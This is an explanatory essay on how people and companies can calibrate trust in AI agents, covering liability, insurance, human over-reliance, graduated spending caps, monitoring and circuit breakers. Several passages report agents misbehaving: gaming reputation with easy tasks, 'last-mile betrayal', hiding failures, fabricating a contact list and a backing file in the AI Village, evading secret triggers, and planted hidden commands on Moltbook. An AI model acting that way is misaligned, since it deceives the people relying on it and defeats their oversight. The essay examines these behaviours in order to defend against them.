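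The directive has limits that matter on an open network. It compensates only individuals, so the power company could not use it to recover its own losses. It also exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity, which may well include the model behind an anonymous agent. And if liability makes companies avoid agents they cannot identify, more business will go to a few large controllers. Someone would then be answerable, but the economy would move closer to Schneier's single agency of lawyers.

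Even if victims can find the controller, it may be unable to pay. Suppose a small developer has $50,000 in assets, and its agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $999,000 blackout. The developer can lose only its $50,000, so its expected loss is $1,000 a year. Suppose better testing would cost $5,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. The developer's expected loss would fall by only $750 a year, so it would probably not pay for the testing, even though the expected damage from blackouts would fall by almost $15,000 a year.

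Compulsory insurance would make the tests worth paying for. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, full cover would cost $19,980 a year at a 2% risk and $4,995 at 0.5%, so spending $5,000 on tests would save the developer about $15,000 on its premium. Insurance is also easier on small developers than a deposit of the full $999,000 would be, because they pay only for the risk. A market could then admit an agent even if customers don't know who controls it, as long as the insurer does.

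The insurer has to be able to tell a developer with a 2% risk from one with a 0.5% risk. If it cannot, it will charge both the same, and testing will not save either of them money. Insurance therefore depends on test results, attestation and audits, and cannot replace them.

Insurers would also struggle with failures that happen together. If 1,000 districts each have an agent with a 2% yearly risk of causing a blackout, the premiums total about $20 million a year. When the agents fail independently, about 20 districts have a blackout in a typical year, and the premiums roughly cover the damage. If all the agents share one fault, most years pass without a claim, but in about one year out of 50 insurers owe $999 million, or about 50 years of premiums.

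The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, the owners of large reactors must buy private insurance, and all of them must contribute if one accident causes more damage than that insurance covers. The law also caps what the industry must pay, so the public still bears part of the risk of a very large accident. A shared pool like this for AI agents that run power grids would give each controller a financial reason to care how well the others test their agents.

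## Matching people's trust to what a system can do

Even with good test results, honest records and full insurance, a person often still has to decide whether to follow an AI system's recommendation. An operator can wrongly accept or overrule the dispatch agent's recommendation to start a generator, even if the company chose the agent well.

Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of earlier research, describes people trusting automation too much or too little. When the automatic navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

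The ship's crew over-relied on their system, depending on it more than its performance justified, while the mill operators under-relied on theirs. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a conference paper, describes a form of over-reliance called automation bias, in which people defer to a system even when they have evidence that it is wrong.

How much people rely on a system depends on their trust in it and on other factors, such as workload. A busy operator may not have time to switch on a system they trust or to check one they distrust.

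### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust fits a system. One is calibration, the match between the person's trust and the system's capability. If a dispatch agent is right 99% of the time, an operator who expects that accuracy is well calibrated, while one who expects 99.99% overtrusts it.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Suppose someone rates her trust at eight out of ten for an agent that is right 99% of the time and nine for one that is right 99.99% of the time. The first agent would lose her company money and the second would make it money, but she trusts them almost equally.

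Specificity is how closely trust follows the parts of a system and the conditions it works in. With high functional specificity, a firm trusts its agent to repair the website but not to draft the lease. With high temporal specificity, trust changes from moment to moment with the system's capability. If an agent does well in mild weather but badly in a heatwave, its operator would leave it alone in April and watch it closely on the hottest afternoons of July.

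### Three users of the same system

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Three people each decide which ones to accept.

| User | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Share of all recommendations accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90% | 18 |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 32 |
| C | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% | 4 |

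User B accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, so he would do no worse by choosing at random which 80% to accept. He still looks perfectly calibrated, because his overall acceptance rate matches the system's 80% accuracy. If a mistake means accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one, he makes 32 mistakes out of every 100 recommendations. He would make only 20 if he accepted everything.

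User A accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones, so she has a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. Only User C's trust follows the evidence closely.

The best policy for someone like B depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation costs $10 and rejecting a right one costs $1. Accepting every recommendation then costs $200, and ignoring the system costs $80. A's mistakes cost $144 and B's cost $176, so both would be better off ignoring it, while C's cost only $22.

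B and C would report following the system's advice equally often, so an average level of trust cannot show whether people trust a system at the right times. A rise in the average is not necessarily an improvement either. If B began to accept every recommendation, he would accept 16 more right ones and four more wrong ones, and would be no better at telling them apart.

### What surveys of trust can show

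The largest recent survey, whose overall result Everett and colleagues cited, is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers questioned people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They randomly assigned each person one of four topics (generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general) and asked how willing that person was to trust it.

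Overall, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, ranging from 42% for hiring and promotion to 52% for healthcare. Gillespie and colleagues found that more people thought AI systems technically able to give accurate and helpful results (65%) than thought them safe, secure and ethically sound (52%).

The share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. Differences between the systems can hardly explain the gap, because people in many countries use the same few chatbots. Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. Lee and See cite older research showing that general trust in other people varies a great deal between countries, and they warn that findings about trust in automation in one culture may not hold in another.

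In 17 of the countries, Gillespie's team could compare the answers with those from a survey in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about them rose from 49% to 62%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had learned more about what the systems can and cannot do. That would make people's trust better calibrated, but the team could not confirm this because it did not measure how reliable the systems were. It also questioned different people in each survey, so it could not track how any individual's views changed.

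Respondents also answered well before agents that can complete a purchase became widely available. Visa surveyed people about payments more recently, but it asked a different question and only in one country.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Many people use AI without saying they trust it. In the global survey, 66% of people used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust statistically account for only about 23% of the variation in use.

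Employees' reports of how they work come closer to measuring reliance. The workplace part of the survey covered more than 32,000 people, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Two thirds of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, though this includes 24% who said they did so rarely. The other 42% did so at least sometimes. More than half said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

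Gillespie and colleagues looked for what predicts whether employees examine AI output critically. Knowledge of AI had the strongest positive weight in their statistical model, at 0.41, while trust in AI at work had a negative weight of −0.24. Employees who trusted AI more tended to check its output less. The model cannot show that trust caused less checking, because people who dislike checking may also be more likely to say they trust the tools.

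Training people doesn't fully solve the problem either. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%). But they were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after the researchers allowed for how often employees used AI.

People who generally trust automation may still notice its faults. Lee and See describe a 1993 laboratory experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the failures in a system whose reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. The scale measured a general tendency to trust automation, whereas the survey asked specifically about AI at work.

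All the survey's figures on behaviour are self-reported. Employees may be ashamed to admit that they don't check, or may not remember. To find out whether people can tell when an AI is right, researchers have to show them answers whose accuracy is already known.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people in the United States. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. The results about people will probably stay valid for longer.

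Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which chatbot users don't normally see. They deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure.

They measured calibration by sorting answers into groups by stated confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. If N is the number of answers, and n is the number in a group, the error is

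the sum over all groups of (n/N) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a person gives 90% confidence to 20 answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confidence to another 20, of which 50% are right. Her confidence is 30 percentage points too high for the first group and 10 points too high for the second, so her calibration error is the average, 20 points. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 29 points, and it was almost the same whether or not they rated themselves as knowledgeable about the topic.

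This measure alone would give user B a perfect score if he was 80% confident in every recommendation. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is how often a person has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If accepting a recommendation counts as more confidence than rejecting it, and ties count as half, A scores about 0.63, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.94.

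The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, slightly worse than user A. The models' internal numbers contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

### Changing how the system expresses confidence

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations by stating that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They also varied the length, from a bare statement of the answer to a long explanation. As one would hope, people were more confident in an answer when the explanation expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

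The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. People who read those responses were better calibrated, and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, than people who had read the ordinary explanations. The researchers simulated this from existing data and did not test a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence throughout, but that approach is easy enough to be worth trying.

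Better wording did not improve people's decisions, however. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to give their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. The wording helped them see that the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know the right answer.

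Doubt is therefore useful only to someone who has an alternative. A power company's operator who distrusts a recommendation can dispatch the power herself if she still knows how. In the global survey, 49% of employees who used AI said they at least sometimes relied on it to do a task instead of learning to do it. An operator who learned the job that way could, like the participants, suspect that a recommendation was bad but have nothing better to replace it with.

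### Explanations, pauses and feedback

An explanation could help by exposing a mistake in the system's reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues call the evidence mixed, citing experiments in which software highlighted the parts of a picture or document behind its suggestion. Their own result suggests this may be partly because readers respond to how long an explanation is. If so, a long justification of a wrong answer may do more harm than no explanation.

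Another approach is to make people think before they accept a recommendation. A program can hide its recommendation until the user has entered her own answer, or make her wait before she can click. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos whose title reports that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. A pause only gives the user time, so it should help most when she knows enough to find the mistake if she looks. The waiting also adds up when requests are frequent. A 30-second wait on each of 100 requests a day takes 50 minutes.

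People also need to find out when they were wrong, but they have few chances to do so when a system is reliable. If an operator reviews 20 decisions a day from an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, she will see a wrong one about once in 50 working days. She may miss it and conclude that the agent is always right. In Gillespie's survey, employees who had suffered bad effects from AI at work were more likely to examine its output, but the weight in the model was only 0.06. Employees who trusted AI more were less likely to examine its output, and the weight for trust was four times as large.

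The company can give the operator the missing experience by mixing known bad recommendations into her queue, without letting them take effect, and telling her afterwards which ones she missed. This also lets the company measure how well she checks and score her as in the example of A, B and C. Some operators would resent the deception, so the company should tell them in advance that it does this.

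### Why a friendly manner raises trust

People react to computers in some of the ways they react to other people. Lee and See describe research from the 1990s and early 2000s in which users more readily accepted software whose personality resembled their own. Dominant users preferred advice worded as "You should definitely do this", and submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this".

A company that fitted the wording of its advice to each customer's personality might win more trust from everyone without correcting any errors. This would also destroy the signal that Steyvers and colleagues wanted to create, because the use of "definitely" would depend on the customer's personality instead of the chance that the advice is right.

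Lee and See's account of what people base trust on helps explain why a chatbot's warm tone can win trust. They distinguish performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Users can rarely inspect a chatbot's process, and they learn about its performance slowly, but they notice its manner in the first sentence. Warmth in a person is some evidence of good intentions, though a fraudster can fake it. But whoever controls a chatbot sets its tone for millions of users at once and can keep it the same whatever the system is doing for them.

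Developers commonly train models on people's choices between possible answers, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may teach models, without anyone intending it, to sound more convincing than their accuracy warrants, though they did not test this hypothesis. They also hypothesize that a model that has committed to an answer goes on to produce whatever text fits it.

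A friendly tone can be useful, since a nervous patient may describe her symptoms more fully to a chatbot that seems kind. A developer can test whether the tone also misleads users by giving two groups the same answers, in a warm tone for one group and a plain tone for the other. If the warm-tone group accepts more wrong answers, the tone has raised their trust even though the answers were no more reliable.

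### How users supervise agents as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software, in their own work. By default, users have to approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see something wrong.

New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and this rose to more than 40% with experience. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.

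Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the system, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving every step. This is plausible, though The Decoder, a technology news site, put more weight on how little interruptions rose compared with the extra freedom users gave the system. Part of the shift may also come from users changing a default setting they found tedious.

Neither figure shows whether users interrupt at the right moments. Someone who stopped the agent at random in 9% of turns would look the same in the data as someone who stopped it only before a mistake. Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is what well-calibrated trust would look like, but the staff know the product unusually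 well.

The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from at least about 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes by January. The increase was smooth, with no jump when a better model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users build trust gradually and that existing models could handle more independence than people give them. It might equally mean that users are slow to notice changes in capability, which would be a problem if an update made the agent worse.

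Anthropic compares these turns with METR's estimate that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, though it acknowledges the two measures are not directly comparable. An agent given tasks of that length would fail half the time, so users who let their agents work for shorter periods may simply want a higher success rate.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step is harder when there are more steps, so people supervise less where the work is hardest to judge. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic relied on its own model to classify the actions.

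An agent can do some of the supervising itself by asking when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Asking also helps only with mistakes that the agent has some reason to suspect.

### When requests outnumber attention

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company thinks many users click without reading, and gives this as a reason to have software screen the actions instead.

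The approval rate does not prove the point. Suppose 30 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would reject exactly those 30 and approve 97%. A reviewer who rejected 3% at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about one of the 30. The two reviewers differ in the same way as users C and B, and to tell them apart Anthropic would have to know which requests people rejected.

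Other evidence suggests that habit plays a part. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post about the same data, contrasts people's approval of single commands with their response when the agent shows them a plan for the whole job. Anthropic also suggests that users push back more in some situations than in others. A user reviewing a plan makes one decision, about something she understands, before she has grown tired of deciding.

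Simple arithmetic shows why approval weakens as requests multiply. Suppose a programmer can spend an hour a day on reviews, a careful review takes two minutes, and it catches 90% of harmful requests. She can review 30 requests carefully and has to wave the rest through. If she cannot tell in advance which ones deserve attention, this is what she catches:

| Requests a day | Share reviewed carefully | Share of harmful requests caught |
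|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 10% | 9% |

Asking her about fewer requests can therefore help her catch more of the harmful ones. If software sent her only the 30 requests it ranked as riskiest out of the 300, and these included 80% of the harmful ones, she would catch 72% of all harmful requests instead of 9%. The software would then need testing as well, because nobody would review a harmful request that it ranked as safe.

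Approving an AI agent's requests without careful review may make sense for the person doing it. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause $500 of damage, and a careful review catches 90% of these. Each review then prevents 45 cents of damage on average, but if it takes two minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, it costs $2. If the damage were $50,000, each review would be worth $45 and she should take the time. But if most of that loss would fall on customers whose data the agent leaked, she might still click through, because most of the benefit of reviewing would go to them.

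Telling her to be more careful will not change these numbers much. Her employer can give her more time or send her fewer requests, and can set fixed limits, such as a spending cap, for decisions that do not need her judgement.

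## Granting authority in steps as evidence accumulates

A fixed spending cap applies equally to an agent that has made 3,000 good purchases and one that started this morning. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose adjusting the limits as evidence accumulates, an approach they call graduated authority. An agent that has earned little trust works under strict constraints, such as mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a strong record works with much less intervention.

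One reason to grant authority in steps is that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do. Reid and colleagues report that risk assessors normally expect such a list, so many agents never get beyond the trial stage. Companies usually respond by narrowing the agent's job until a list is possible. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company could instead treat the agent more like an apprentice and let evidence build up. They add that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody can discipline an AI system or hold it answerable.

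### One record, different thresholds

Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Each party that delegates a task sets its own private threshold of trust for that task, so two customers can read the same record and reasonably make different decisions. If an agent has completed 300 orders without a mistake, a florist may let it buy $1,000 of stock unsupervised, while a hospital pharmacy may still want a person to confirm every order.

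A private threshold mainly protects the party that sets it, not others whom a failure would harm, such as the households in a blackout. Competition also rewards agents that skip expensive checks, so Tomašev and colleagues want "safety floors", which are checks that nobody can waive for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions. They also worry that without these floors, poorer users will have to rely on agents whose work nobody has verified.

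### What the threshold depends on

Tomašev and colleagues list 11 properties of a task that affect how to delegate it. Three of them do most to determine how much authority an agent should have:

- Criticality is how severe the consequences of a failure would be.
- Verifiability is how easily and cheaply somebody can check the result.
- Reversibility is how far somebody can undo the effects.

A weakness in one property matters less if another is favourable. Nobody can prove that a logo is good, but a company can throw away a bad draft. A payment may be irreversible, but a program can first check that it goes to a known supplier. Dispatching power is unfavourable on all three properties, because a mistake can black out a district and nobody can fully check the decision beforehand or undo the blackout afterwards.

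A seemingly trivial task can also require a lot of trust if it gives an agent access to private information. An agent that reads all of a user's email to write a birthday message could leak something she can never make secret again.

Tomašev and colleagues would let agents hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get permission only when it needed it and only for the length of the task, sometimes with a person's approval. They also recommend dividing a task until each part can be checked. In a market report, for example, a program can check the sources and calculations, but the conclusions need a person's judgement.

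### Working out the cap

The rule of three, which puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3/n after n tasks without a failure, gives a simple way to set a cap. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of at most $10 per task, and a failure loses everything at risk in that task. The most that the agent may put at risk is then

cap = $10 / (3/n)

With no record at all, the company cannot rule out that the agent fails every time, so the cap starts at $10.

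| Tasks completed | Failures | Highest failure rate the company cannot rule out | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | $10 |
| 30 | 0 | 10% | $100 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1 | about 1.6% | about $630 |
| 300 | 2 | about 2.1% | about $480 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | $10,000 |

One failure in 300 tasks lowers the cap by little more than a third, because the $1,000 cap already allowed for a failure rate of up to 1%. The agent can regain the $1,000 cap by completing another 174 tasks without a failure. But if the company discovers that the agent hid the failure, it should lower the cap much further, because the agent may have hidden others.

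The cap can be higher when failures can be reversed or caught early. If the company can recover 80% of a mistaken payment, a failure costs a fifth as much, and the cap after 300 clean tasks rises from $1,000 to $5,000. A check that catches 90% of failures before they do harm would instead raise it to $10,000.

The acceptable loss should also reflect what the task is worth. With a limit of $10, the dispatch agent would need almost 300,000 error-free decisions before the company could let it risk a $999,000 blackout. At one decision every five minutes, that would take nearly three years. But each correct decision saves $1,000 in fuel. If the company accepts an expected loss up to that amount, 3,000 error-free trials are enough, the same number it needed before letting the agent act without a check. It can run those trials in a simulator, so a good new agent does not have to spend years on small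 jobs.

### What the cap assumes

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If customers notice only half of them, the failure rate could still be 2% after 300 tasks with no known failures, and the cap should be $500.

The cap also has to limit the harm an agent can do, which may far exceed the price of its work. A wrong $40 forecast could lead to a blackout that costs $999,000. A company that looked only at price would let a new seller supply such a forecast after about a dozen small jobs.

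A cap on each task does not limit the total, so the company also needs a daily limit. An agent that handles 200 tasks a day under a $1,000 cap could lose $200,000 before anyone discovers a fault that affects all of them. It could also split a $5,000 purchase into five smaller ones to stay within the cap.

Finally, the rule assumes that the agent stays the same and that its next tasks resemble its earlier ones. An agent can exploit the second assumption. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

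Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 easy tasks but once in ten hard ones. It has a 97% chance of completing 300 easy tasks without a failure and so earning a $1,000 cap. If it then takes on a hard task worth $1,000, the expected loss is $100, ten times the company's limit. This can occur without any plan to deceive if customers happen to give the agent easy work first.

The remedy is to keep a separate record for each kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. The agent would then start hard tasks with a cap of $10, and would have only about a 4% chance of completing 30 of them without a failure. But separate records take longer to build. An agent that does ten kinds of work needs 3,000 clean tasks to earn a $1,000 cap in each. Somebody also has to classify the tasks, and sellers will want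 to label easy tasks as hard.

Separate records do not stop an agent from deliberately behaving well until the stakes are high enough and then betraying a customer, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. The rule of three assumes that failures are random, so it does not apply to an agent that chooses when to fail. Customers who fear such betrayal need either a deposit or a controller they can sue.

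### Admitting, monitoring and restraining an agent

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) proposes that agents meet minimum standards, including resistance to hostile inputs, before they do any real work. Each agent would also register a role, such as data analyst, and the market would give it only the tools and data that the role requires. Testers would recertify agents periodically as the tests improved.

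Once the agent is working, the company can monitor its results or how it reaches them. Monitoring the dispatch agent's results shows whether the lights stayed on. Monitoring the process might also show that the agent nearly overloaded the same line three times last week, so the company could lower its authority before a blackout. Monitoring the process takes more effort, and the agent's stated reasons for a decision may not be the real ones.

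Tomašev and colleagues see cheaper monitoring as one of the benefits of trust, but evidence accumulates more slowly with less monitoring. Suppose the company checks all of the agent's first 300 tasks and then one in ten of the next 2,700. If all 570 checked tasks were clean, they justify a cap of $1,900. If the company also counted the unchecked tasks because none had brought a complaint, it would set the cap at $10,000.

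The company can take its time raising a cap, but it may have to lower one within seconds. Tomašev and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, automatic rules that cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly drops or software detects suspicious behaviour. For a whole market, they describe a series of steps, from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Normal operation would resume only after somebody had worked out what went wrong.

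Automatic restrictions give dishonest competitors a new way to harm an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists "reputation sabotage" as a threat, where a customer gives an agent a genuine task and then falsely reports that it failed. If one such report could cancel all the agent's permissions, a competitor could put it out of business for the price of a small job. An unverified complaint should therefore lead to closer checks at most. Investigators also have to distinguish an agent's own failures from cases in which it faithfully carried out a customer's harmful instructions.

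Circuit breakers can cause trouble even when nobody abuses them. If many agents lose their permissions at once, their work goes to other agents, which may become overloaded and fail too. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and higher fees for repeated transfers to slow this down. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact triggers secret where agents share a resource, so that agents cannot stay just below them. Secrecy prevents the public from judging whether the triggers are strict enough, although a regulator could inspect them in confidence.

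A decision to withdraw authority has to reach an agent that is already working. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware and later corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer's system should have made the agent check again before committing the money.

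Stopping an agent may leave the helper agents it started still running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervising agent's shutdown pass automatically to every agent it has started, and that each helper have a time limit in case the shutdown signal never arrives.

### Handing the function back

When a company stops an agent that sorts email, the email waits, but a power grid needs supply to match demand at every moment. If the company cancels a dispatch agent's permissions and human operators need half an hour to reach the control room and understand the state of the grid, nobody makes the next six dispatch decisions. Stopping the agent could then cause the blackout the company wanted to prevent.

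A critical function therefore needs a substitute for the agent before the agent starts work. Without one, the company cannot credibly threaten to withdraw the agent's authority, however bad the evidence becomes. The managers would have to choose between an agent they no longer trust and no dispatch at all, and they would probably keep the agent.

The substitute can be another agent, though one that runs on the same model may have the same fault. Tomašev and colleagues describe contracts that name a backup agent and its payment in advance, so that the task transfers automatically if the first agent fails to prove its progress by a deadline. They would allow automatic transfers when a failure is reversible, but require an immediate stop or a human decision when an irreversible, highly critical task fails. For dispatch, a stop is safe only if someone else takes over.

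If the substitutes for an AI agent are people, they have to stay in practice. Tomašev and colleagues describe an old paradox of automation, in which people lose the routine work that taught them the job but remain responsible for the hardest emergencies. The researchers suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do more efficiently.

In the dispatch example, operators who made 5% of the decisions would make about 14 a day. With the agent that is right 99.99% of the time, this would reduce the company's daily gain of $259,000 by about $13,000. The operators should make some of those decisions on hot evenings, when an emergency is most likely.

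The company also has to plan for many agents stopping at once. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw in a model that dispatches power for 1,000 districts, all 1,000 may need human operators on the same day. A shared team of 50 operators could cover occasional failures but not a recall of the whole model.

### When one agent vouches for another

Suppose the power company's agent, A, hires B to forecast demand, and B hires C to collect weather data. A has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work, with details such as a quality score and the computing time used. A then has to judge how well B monitors its suppliers, and a third party could certify B's monitoring.

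The signature proves that B sent the report, but not that B checked anything. Suppose C gets 5% of its jobs wrong. If B catches 80% of the bad jobs, about 1% of those it passes on are bad, and a cap of about $960 keeps the expected loss to $10. If B signs without looking, 5% are bad and the cap should be $200. The individual reports would look the same in both cases, but A can usually tell the difference by checking a random sample of 100 passed jobs itself. About one would be bad if B is careful, and about five if it is not.

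Tomašev and colleagues hold each agent accountable for its whole task, including the parts it delegates. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's data cause a loss, A claims from B and B claims from C. Because responsibility can become unclear in a long chain, they also propose "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. An agent usually has no money of its own, so its promise to accept liability has value only if its controller or an insurer will pay.

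The meaning of a request can also get lost as it passes along a chain of AI agents. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, a blank departure airport field would prompt the booking agent to ask.

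### How readily agents believe each other

Language models tend to go along with other agents, and this can do a lot of damage. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, researchers placed one persuasive but hostile agent in a group debate. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of its members moved towards a false answer. In another experiment, AI agents played Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. The deceivers won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. This may be partly because the models lie well, and not only because they detect lies poorly.

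Mistakes spread the way lies do. In a third study that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent wrote a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, because the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

False beliefs can persist among AI agents, as happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organise an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real, and one tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each had lost more than eight hours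 of work before a person stepped in.

The agents in the AI Village came from different companies, so using different models was not enough to prevent the mistake. Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, and regularly checking important facts against an outside source. They also suggest giving one agent the job of disagreeing.

An agent's record often consists of other agents' reports, and language models give praise too much weight when they summarise such reports, according to Reid and colleagues. A company that uses these summaries to set limits on an agent's authority will probably set them too high, so it should count failures in the original records. According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, one agent's output can become another's instruction, memory or reason to pay, so an early mistake can spread in many ways.

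### One organisation, shared rules or no authority

The evidence available about an agent depends largely on which of the three settings described by Reid and colleagues it works in.

| Setting | Evidence that can support trust | Who can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Its own tests, complete logs, and knowledge of where each agent came from | The organisation |
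| Several organisations follow a shared framework | Contracts, joint tests, shared identities and logs, and a record kept by the platform | The agent's owner, or the platform within its own system |
| No authority covers all the agents | Credentials from an issuer that both sides accept, and proof of each piece of work | The agent's owner, if anyone can find it |

A company that governs all its agents is best placed to use the cap rule, because it can see every task and knows when a model has changed. But it can wrongly assume that it governs every agent in a conversation, for example when customers start sending their own agents to a help desk built for people.

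Under a shared framework, a company cannot inspect its partners' agents, but the rules can require joint tests and make everyone report failures. The framework also has to limit the agents' combined actions. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a renewable resource, such as fish in a lake. The models received neutral instructions, and in most rounds they soon used up the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available. This can happen even if every agent stays within its own limit. A shared quota can prevent it, but a company that restrains only its own agents will lose out to the others.

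Reid and colleagues make distrust the default when agents have no common authority over them. Nobody vouches for a stranger's agent, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of trustworthiness because a hostile agent can behave well until it has something to gain by behaving badly. A misunderstanding may also look the same as an attack. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they can't rule out one that the agent has reason to hide.

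The cap rule helps little when an agent can change its name after a failure or invent its own customers. Its record is then almost no evidence that it can be trusted, so the cap should stay at about $10 however many successes it claims. A customer can safely risk more only when the deal itself provides protection, such as escrow.

Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, already face these conditions. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced its more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human principals, an average of about 88 each. Another study found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden commands for other agents to obey.

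A company can still let its agent deal with strangers if it gives the agent a narrow job and few tools. It can let the agent do more by joining voluntary systems for identity and reputation. But Reid and colleagues found no working reputation system that both resists Sybil identities and encourages agents to report bad experiences. They also found no arrangement for stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that ordered such a halt would have legal protection. Until somebody can order such a halt, a company that runs a critical function has good reason to keep its agents away from strangers.
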